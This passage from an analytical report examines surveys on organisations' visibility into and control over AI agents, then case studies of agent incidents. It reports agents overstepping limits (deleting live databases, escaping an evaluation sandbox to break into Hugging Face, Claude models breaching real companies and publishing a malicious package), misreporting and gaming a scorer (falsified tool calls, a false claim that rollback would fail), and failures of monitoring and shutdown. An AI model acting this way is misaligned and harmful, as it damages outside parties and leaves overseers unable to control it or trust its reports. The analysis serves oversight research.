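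These positions are compatible if companies reserve human approval for a few decisions that a person has the time and knowledge to make. A senior engineer reading a finished code change is better able to make a sound decision than someone answering her sixtieth prompt about a shell command. Senior engineers could still tire if agents produce enough code. In the survey of 203 developers, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce.

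Companies can also remove prompts by making the actions behind them less dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code produced 84 per cent fewer prompts when it ran commands in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. In the database migration, a sandbox with write access to the old database would have allowed the deletions without a prompt.

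An automated reviewer might well have stopped the command that deleted 1,900 records, since the command was destructive and the instruction hadn't mentioned deletion. If the reviewer had then asked the supervisor for permission, the outcome would have depended on whether she still read approval prompts.

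## Surveys of organisations that run agents

Anthropic's counts cover one company's product, so they can't show how organisations in general keep track of their agents. Surveys offer a broader view, with answers from hundreds or thousands of people. But most of these surveys have a sponsor with something to sell, and small differences in wording can greatly change the answers. Software companies, consultants and journalists still often quote the results as proof that companies can't see or audit what their agents do.

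### What respondents reported

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, whose software restricts which systems can reach one another. *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, also from Help Net Security, covers a survey of 3,600 managers for Avanade, a technology consultancy. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff, according to *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026). The business website Under30CEO gives that survey's figures on agents.

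The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, published two surveys within a week in April 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing machine accounts, paid for the survey announced in the CSA's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) and helped write its questions. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, did the same for the survey announced in the CSA's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

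Some surveys also covered control. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) presents a survey the company ran with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* gives the survey's sample size as 202. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes a survey by Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software. ISACA (2026), a professional body for auditors and security specialists, ran a poll.

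The press releases and articles paraphrase the questions, and the table keeps close to their wording.

| Sponsor | Sample | Respondents | Answer, as reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 | IT and security decision-makers | Have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Illumio | 1,100 | The same | Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Avanade | 3,600 | Managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Need a better way to approve, monitor and control how AI gets used | 87% |
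| New Relic | 2,575 | IT and engineering leaders and practitioners | Monitor agentic systems | 44% |
| Token Security (CSA) | 418 | IT and security professionals | Discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
| Zenity (CSA) | 445 | IT and security professionals | Have had agents exceed their intended permissions | 53% |
| Cequence (EMA) | 202 | Technology and security leaders | Are confident that agents have no more access than they need | 94% |
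| Rubrik | Over 1,600 | IT and security leaders | Have full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 | Audit, security, privacy and technology specialists | Don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% |

### Claimed visibility and the ability to audit

If Illumio put both questions to all 1,100 people, 924 claimed visibility and 539 said they could see and audit every action. At least 385 people, or 35 per cent of the sample, therefore claimed visibility without claiming that they could audit every action. The share could be as high as 51 per cent, but only if everyone who denied having visibility also claimed to be able to audit everything. That combination of answers is unlikely, so the true figure is probably close to 35 per cent.

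These people's answers may be consistent. A security manager can reasonably claim visibility into how AI systems access data if she knows which accounts the agents use and which databases those accounts can open. The company in the migration example could have claimed this visibility because it knew that the cleaning subagent had access to the old database. To say yes to the second question, it would have needed a record of the delete command and a way to find it.

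The word "every" also sets a strict standard, since a company that can trace 99 actions in 100 has to answer no, as does one that keeps no logs. The 51 per cent who didn't claim to see and audit every action may therefore include some organisations with very good records. The question also combines two abilities, so a company with complete logs but no live display might not know how to answer. Neither question covers whether anyone would notice a harmful action in time to stop it.

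A journalist could accurately report from the same survey that most companies can see what their AI is doing, or that half of them can't audit it. Neither headline would be much use to readers who didn't know what question the survey had asked.

The differences between surveys are even larger. Among Rubrik's respondents, 23 per cent reported "full" visibility into their agents, and Rubrik considers even that figure too high. In the survey for Token Security, 68 per cent had high confidence in their visibility. Netskope (2026), a security company, reports that 94 per cent of respondents have gaps in their visibility of AI activity. A company could truthfully give the typical answer in all three of the Illumio, Token Security and Netskope surveys, because it can have visibility, feel confident about it and still have gaps.

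More specific questions produce more useful evidence about auditability, because engineers can answer them from direct knowledge without judging whether their company's visibility is good. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026) reports on a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security company, in which 53 per cent of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. This is the same shared-account problem as in the migration. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) points to the same weakness.

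Palo Alto Networks also found that 40 per cent of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. This figure counts past failures, so the other 60 per cent may include organisations that have never tried to do so. The rate was highest in the financial sector, at 46 per cent. Financial companies might keep worse records than others, or they might investigate more often.

### Monitoring and missing denominators

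In New Relic's survey, 38 per cent of the 278 respondents in financial services reported monitoring agentic systems, compared with 44 per cent in the wider group. Under30CEO reports that 22 per cent of financial firms run agents with no monitoring. These two figures leave 40 per cent of the financial firms unaccounted for. Some may have no agents, some may monitor only part of what their agents do, and some respondents may not have known the answer.

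If none of the remaining 40 per cent have agents, then 38 of every 60 firms with agents monitor them, or 63 per cent. If every firm has agents, the figure is 38 per cent. It is therefore unclear whether most firms with agents have begun to monitor them.

Monitoring can also mean several things. Software of the kind New Relic sells can show whether a system is slow or has stopped working, but monitoring only for those problems would have missed the deletions in the migration. Respondents expected coverage of agents to reach about 75 per cent within a year, but an organisation could reach that level and still be unable to catch such deletions.

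Avanade's question is harder still to interpret because it combines approving, monitoring and controlling. A manager could agree with it because approvals are too slow or because nobody seems to be watching. Many respondents seem to have held both views. Of the managers surveyed, 87 per cent wanted faster authorisation, and 91 per cent of those (about 79 per cent of the sample) also wanted a more effective approach to approval, monitoring and control. Dissatisfaction is widespread, but the result doesn't identify which of the three gaps is responsible.

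### Questions about control

The survey for Token Security covered graduated control separately from visibility. At 53 per cent of organisations, agents ran autonomously on low-risk tasks and humans reviewed higher-risk actions. Another 24 per cent kept a human in the loop for most tasks, and 13 per cent used fully autonomous models. More than half therefore reported a simple system of tiers, which is evidence against the claim that organisations can only let an agent run or stop it.

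However, the tiers may be weakly enforced. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38 per cent of organisations require human approval, 24 per cent require a log entry, and only 11 per cent automatically block the action.

In the Cequence survey, 33 per cent gave agents only the access they needed, and 34 per cent checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. Yet 94 per cent were confident that their agents had no excess access, so at least 61 per cent were confident of this without limiting agents to the access they needed. Thirty-two per cent could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps.

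Other results suggest that organisations also have trouble stopping agents and undoing their actions. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reports that 35 per cent of security leaders can't shut down a rogue agent once it is in use. That figure is surprisingly high, given that most of the products Staufer and colleagues examined have a documented way to pause or stop them. Some leaders may run agents their own staff built, or may not know that their product has such a control. ISACA's finding that 56 per cent don't know how quickly they could stop a system is weaker evidence, because they may still be able to stop it, and an auditor or privacy specialist might have no reason to know how long that takes.

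In Rubrik's survey, 88 per cent of respondents said they couldn't roll back an agent's actions without disrupting their systems. Rollback without disruption is a demanding standard, and a company that can't meet it may still be able to recover lost records from a backup.

*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports survey results from JumpCloud, an IT management company, in which the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40 to 25 per cent in six months. In Token Security's survey, 77 per cent (53 plus 24) had some form of human review, at least for riskier work. The figures differ possibly because JumpCloud specified review beforehand, while Token Security's answers could include review afterwards. If so, many organisations that report human review check an agent's actions only after any damage is done.

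The figures for control are mostly lower than those for visibility, but this doesn't show that control is the bigger gap, because surveys tend to ask about particular control mechanisms and often ask for only a general impression of visibility. When a survey asks both kinds of question about the same subject, the figure for the specific question is usually much lower. Illumio's figures fall from 84 to 49 per cent and Cequence's from 94 to 33. In a survey by the security company Delinea, covered in Security MEA's *90% of Firms Pressure Security Teams to Loosen AI Identity Controls*, 82 per cent were confident that they could discover machine accounts with access to production systems, but fewer than one in three checked the activity of such accounts or agents in real time.

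### Incident rates from 47 to 95 per cent

The two CSA surveys found different rates of agent incidents. In Zenity's, 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and in Token Security's, 65 per cent had experienced an agent-related incident. The difference is 18 percentage points, whereas chance would rarely produce one of more than about 6.5 points if both surveys had been random samples of the same population.

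Incidents may have become more common between autumn 2025, when CSA ran the first survey, and January 2026. The samples may also have differed, or the second question may have been broader. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include ordinary automation.

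Other surveys report higher rates. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* reports that 88 per cent of organisations surveyed by AvePoint, a data security company, had at least one security incident. The highest figure comes from Trellix, whose survey of 600 heads of security appears in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). An agent or other autonomous system was linked to an insider incident at 95 per cent of their companies. But 587 of the 600 companies had at least one insider incident, and AI accounted for an average of 28 per cent of incidents, behind careless staff (43 per cent) and deliberate abuse by staff (29 per cent). According to the article, the 95 per cent figure does not show how many incidents were serious.

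Some totals include events that did no harm. Cequence's headline figure of 65 per cent combines the 29 per cent of organisations that had measurable damage with the 36 per cent that caught a near-miss. The 78 per cent reported in DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* includes organisations that had only identified a vulnerability.

CSA's release about Token Security's survey says that 61 per cent reported data exposure "as a result" of incidents. If this figure covers only the organisations that had incidents, the share of the whole sample is about 40 per cent.

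### How a statistic changes as people repeat it

In an online survey of 418 people in January 2026, 82 per cent said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and half of those (41 per cent of the sample) said this had happened more than once. In its headline, CSA described these organisations as ones that "have" unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown once it has been discovered. A high rate of discovery could even be a sign of good visibility, since a company that never looks for agents won't find any.

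CSA contrasts the 82 per cent with the 68 per cent who were highly confident in their visibility. At least half of the sample must have given both answers. Token Security offers the reasonable explanation that teams may see the agents their company has approved but miss the ones employees set up themselves.

The accounting and consulting firm BDO changed the claim again. Its page *Agent Orchestration* says that 82 per cent of organisations had discovered agents "that leadership did not know existed". CSA's release doesn't mention leadership. BDO names CSA but omits the sample size and the sponsor, so readers can't tell that a company selling software for finding agents paid for the figure.

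Another statistic seems to have started with SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. In May 2025, Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reported SailPoint's finding that 52 per cent of companies could track and audit all data that agents used or shared. TechRadar's *Love and hate* gives the sample as 353 IT professionals. In July 2026, Krishna wrote that only 52 per cent of organisations "track or audit" the data their agents access, and mentioned a "48% complete audit and compliance blind spot". She credits NHIMG and doesn't name SailPoint, but the matching figures suggest a common origin.

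If so, the figure's meaning changed considerably. SailPoint's figure was about auditing *all* the data, so a company that could audit 90 per cent of it would still belong to the other 48 per cent. Krishna also concludes that half of organisations can't trace the path an agent took, whereas SailPoint asked about data. Finally, Krishna presents a result from early in the spread of agents as a description of the present.

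SailPoint also reported that agents had taken unintended actions at 80 per cent of companies. *The ghost that governs*, an online article, states that "eighty percent report experiencing unexpected agent actions", in a passage that names no survey or sample. This may be SailPoint's figure with "unintended" changed to "unexpected", or it may come from elsewhere. Without a source, a reader can't find out who answered or what they meant by "unexpected".

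Changing a verb in the account of a survey can make what organisations are willing to do sound like what they already do. In Help Net Security's account of the Illumio survey, roughly three in ten organisations *would* let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment unchecked. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* reports that 32 per cent "let" AI conduct investigations without oversight and 29 per cent "permit" unsupervised code changes.

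According to a press release, CSA found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53 per cent of organisations, and 8 per cent of respondents said this never happened. In the same release, Zenity's chief executive calls violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He apparently counted everyone who didn't answer "never", which would include people who said "rarely" and perhaps people who didn't know.

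### Counting pages instead of surveys

The 82 per cent figure appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, on its report page for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), on Token Security's blog and on BDO's website. Salivio (2026) also reports it in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* on the trade site SecurityBrief Asia, and IT Brief UK (2026) carries the same story under the same title. All six sources rely on the same survey of 418 people, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figure.

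Combining six separate random samples of that size would reduce the margin of error from about 3.7 percentage points to 1.5. Counting the same sample six times leaves the margin at 3.7 and repeats any problem with the wording or the choice of respondents. These samples probably weren't random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A second survey is a better check on the original figure than six repetitions of it. Palo Alto Networks found that 43 per cent of organisations had discovered agents or automated workflows operating without security approval or oversight in the past 12 months. The questions don't match exactly, because an agent can be unknown to the person answering and still have approval. Even so, this figure is about half the original, which should make a reviewer more cautious about it.

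Token Security's survey and Cequence's both produced a figure of 65 per cent, but Token Security's is for organisations with incidents and Cequence's is for out-of-scope actions, including near-misses. A careless reviewer could cite them as two independent measurements of the same thing.

### Who pays, who answers and what counts as an agent

The sponsors' surveys tend to find the gap that the sponsor's product fills. Token Security's survey finds that companies have unknown agents, New Relic's finds agents without monitoring, and Rubrik's finds agent actions that companies can't reverse. In Illumio's survey, only a quarter of respondents say that defining what an agent may do is one of their two main controls. These problems may be real, since companies presumably develop products for problems their customers have. But few sponsors have a commercial reason to ask whether supervisors are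 tired, lack the skill to judge an agent's work or can't overrule their managers. The surveys therefore can't show that visibility and control matter more than attention, skill or authority.

Surveys that cover these subjects also find problems. Among Avanade's respondents, 45 per cent believed that their staff used AI output without checking it, and 37 per cent said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. More than 80 per cent of Rubrik's respondents said manually overseeing agents took more effort than the agents saved. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed*, on a survey by the data protection company Veeam, reports that confidence in spotting a misbehaving agent is higher where the head of security is responsible for the problem than where several groups share responsibility without a clear lead.

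The results also depend on the respondents' jobs, because the surveys record what managers believe. Veeam found that chief executives were far more confident than heads of security and IT that their company had a complete list of its AI systems. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 18 per cent of executives thought AI had high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14 per cent of all respondents. A survey with a larger share of executives could therefore report more visibility or autonomy even if the companies work in the same way.

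What counts as an agent varies between these surveys. Avanade's five categories of AI include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which usually follows a fixed script. Trellix counted "other autonomous systems", and ISACA asked about AI systems in general. According to Palo Alto Networks, 99 per cent of organisations use agents for autonomous or semi-autonomous actions in software development. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, cited in TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*, 23 per cent were scaling an agentic system and another 39 per cent were experimenting. Adoption has grown since then, but differences in definition and sampling probably explain part of the gap between the two surveys.

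Surveys not run or funded by a security vendor, such as ISACA's, avoid some of these problems, although ISACA sells training and certificates in the field. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026) compares industry reports on AI at work with academic research, and describes the academic work as slower and narrower but more transparent and rigorous. The surveys by Wu and colleagues and by Salerno and colleagues fit that description, and the Salerno survey treated audit logs and finer permissions as separate answers. However, both surveys were small, and neither tried to represent whole organisations. A national statistics office could do better by asking a random sample of companies a few narrow questions, such as whether each agent has its own account and when somebody last reconstructed an agent's run.

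## Incidents in which supervision failed

Surveys count incidents but rarely explain how one happened. A detailed account of a single incident can show what the agent had permission to do, who noticed the harm and when, what could have prevented it, and what the records later established. The five cases in this section are unevenly documented, so some of these details are much more certain than others.

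### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the events in public posts as they happened.

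The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the live data. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. He also said it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separate databases would have protected the records even if nobody was watching. The planning mode would have given Lemkin an option between letting the agent work and closing the program.

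When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and said it had panicked. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback wouldn't work. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he was able to restore.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, published an account of a similar loss in March 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes groups of servers and databases from a written description. He wanted to remove some duplicates he had created by accident, and the agent proposed having Terraform destroy them. This sounded reasonable to him, so he let the agent proceed. But the description Terraform was using also covered the live course platform, and the command removed it along with its database and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the database about a day later.

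Grigorev knew which command was coming and had time to stop it, but he didn't know everything it would remove. A list of the affected systems would have helped him more than finer controls for stopping the agent. Similarly, reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did better when the prompt included facts about the consequences. Deletion protection, which Grigorev added afterwards, would have worked without his intervention.

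### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI turns off its usual cyber safeguards for this test to measure what a model can do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

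According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents used this server as a message board and a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated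 scorer. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time, an internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
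| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run that is using the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that someone or something has gained administrator control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
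| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

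OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement publicly on 21 July.

The decision of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in. The responders had found the message board and knew which evaluation was using it, so better visibility could have changed the outcome only if it had also made the danger clearer. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's significance. One group's findings apparently didn't reach the people who needed them, just as a subagent's findings can fail to reach the orchestrator.

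Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The description is fair, but the signals are easier to recognise in hindsight. Judging the on-call staff would require knowing how many similar alerts they handled that spring and how many turned out to be harmless.

### What could have stopped the attack

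People could not realistically have approved each action, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and nobody knew which actions to look at. The attack itself wasn't especially fast. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with a full log could handle about 93 requests an hour, so two people could in principle have kept up with the attack's average rate.

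OpenAI states that its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system knowing what the agents had done. The actual alert, on 27 June, came two weeks before the break-in, and the run continued.

Some of OpenAI's changes address the failure to act on an alert. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who may decide to pause or end a run. Shutting down the model family in July took days. Staff reported all its workloads stopped by 23 July, then found another version of the model running and shut it down on 29 July. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to stop evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task.

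Better isolation could have prevented the attack without anyone reading an alert. Many sandboxes shared one package server and one set of login details, so agents that were supposed to work separately could affect one another. After the attack, OpenAI removed the server from this environment and began requiring two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work. OpenAI also reports that its standard instructions and harness for customers reduced attempts to compromise other systems more than 100-fold in a later test, although it calls some of these experiments preliminary.

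### What the records established

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack but couldn't identify the attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and so blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

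Much of the later reconstruction relied on logs from an outside service the agents had used. If the agents had deleted those logs, Hugging Face would have known less.

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed might not have made the connection much faster, because the agents routed requests through other people's accounts and machines.

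OpenAI had far more complete records, including the agents' reasoning, but they were hard to use. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 traces, many millions of tokens long. They spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The traces didn't record when each action happened, so the researchers had to estimate the times. Most traces were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

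The researchers delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. When preparing a chart, one analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The researchers also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading, which may have made some behaviour look more innocent than it was.

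About 7 per cent of the traces contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed one action but the agent had carried out another. The agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two accounts conflict unless those logs differ from the traces the researchers received.

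The two accounts also differ on why the agents acted, even though the agents' reasoning was recorded. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible.

The outside investigation can't confirm OpenAI's account of its own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal starting date but say almost all the traces they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or investigation process. The explanation of what happened on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

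### Medicare files in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was informed 84 days later, on 10 September.

The dates show a long delay but don't explain it. If OpenAI knew about the access in June, the main failure after the event was in deciding whom to tell and how soon, and a notification deadline would help. If it found the access only later, while searching old traces, the records were good enough to reveal the access but nobody had noticed it at the time, so better monitoring is needed. The dates also don't show whether somebody gave the agent too much access or the agent exceeded its permissions.

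### Anthropic's three breaches

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests, the earliest in April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret.

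In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, obtained login details and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but that didn't make it stop.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the third case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

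That last model stopped its attack without human intervention, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the breaches while they were happening. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either. Anthropic acknowledges it could have helped to check the internet connections beforehand, monitor the logs in real time or review them more thoroughly. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

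The records were good. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs, of which six were involved in the breaches. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic needed to search all the runs for a particular sign of trouble, and nobody had done so until OpenAI's announcement.

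Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). This is the company's judgement of its own product. However, Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The company was arranging an outside review by METR when it published the account. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also reports that the breaches led to a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

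### Where the time went

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to the break-in at Hugging Face | 14 days |
| End of the attack to OpenAI linking it to its own agents | 7 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI making that link | 4 days |
| Medicare access to the Australian government being informed | 84 days |
| Anthropic's earliest breach, in April, to its discovery | 85 to 114 days |
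| Anthropic's discovery to notifying the organisations | 3 days |

The long delays have different causes. Anthropic took about three months to notice a breach, then three days to start telling the organisations concerned. Hugging Face detected its attacker within days, but establishing whose agents were responsible took longer. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The attack ran over a weekend, so its earlier alerts may have been slower. In the two business cases, the supervisors found out quickly because a missing database is easy to notice.

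### Causes compared

In the table, a gap counts as a cause if closing it would probably have prevented the harm, shortened it or made it easier to trace.

| Case | Missing visibility | Missing graduated control | Missing auditability | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Little sign of it | Yes, no enforceable freeze | Little sign of it | Agent could write to live data |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, the full effect of the command wasn't clear | Partly, no separate check on destroying live systems | Little sign of it | Excessive access, unprotected database, trust in the agent's proposal |
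| Hugging Face | Partly, staff saw warnings but missed their significance | Partly, no quick way to stop selected runs everywhere | Partly, attacker unidentified and some traces incomplete or falsified | Faulty isolation, shared login details, impossible tasks, unclear authority, agents' own behaviour |
| Medicare | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Access to non-public files, late notification |
| Anthropic | Yes, nobody was monitoring the runs closely | Little sign of it | No, stored traces revealed the breaches | Open internet connection, no limits on targets, models' misjudgements |

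Isolation or access appears in the last column of every row. This is partly inevitable. An agent can't damage a system it can't reach, so an investigator can nearly always point to access the agent shouldn't have had. The finding is still useful where the access served no purpose. Anthropic's tests didn't require the internet, and Lemkin's agent didn't need to write to live data during a freeze. Grigorev's case is harder because he did want the agent to delete something.

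Visibility was a problem in most of the cases with enough detail to judge, but the problem took different forms. Nobody was watching at Anthropic, where a live display might have helped staff. OpenAI's on-call team looked at the right activity and decided it could continue, so the team probably needed a clearer rule about when to stop it.

### Incidents that leave no record

An agent's mistake becomes a public incident only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to an agent and decides to disclose it. Each step is harder without records. Anthropic could find breaches from April because it had kept the traces. If it had deleted them, the two organisations that hadn't noticed anything might never have found out.

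Known incidents therefore underrepresent the cases in which auditability was worst. Suppose agents cause 200 harmful incidents, half at organisations with good records and half at organisations with poor ones. If 40 of the incidents at organisations with good records become public, but only 5 of the others do, then 40 of the 45 known incidents, or 89 per cent, will come from organisations with good records. Someone who studied only the known incidents would conclude that poor records are a minor problem, although they affected half of all incidents.

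Failures can also go uncounted within a single incident. Wijk and colleagues found the falsified tool calls that were easy to spot. Any more skilful ones would have been less likely to be counted, so 7 per cent may be too low.

The kind of harm also affects whether anyone notices a failure. People notice a missing database within hours, but the company in the migration example would discover its 300 wrongly deleted customers one complaint at a time, and might blame each case on a typing error. AI developers' tests are probably overrepresented because these companies store detailed traces and have specialists who can search them, while few ordinary businesses could search 141,006 runs in two days.

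Disclosures can also prompt one another. OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's search, so the two cases are not independent evidence of how common such breaches are. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's briefing, similarly warns that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Incidents also don't show how often supervision works, because a supervisor who refuses a dangerous command usually leaves nothing to report.

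Outside investigations could correct some of this, but companies control access to the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes, a task that could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.
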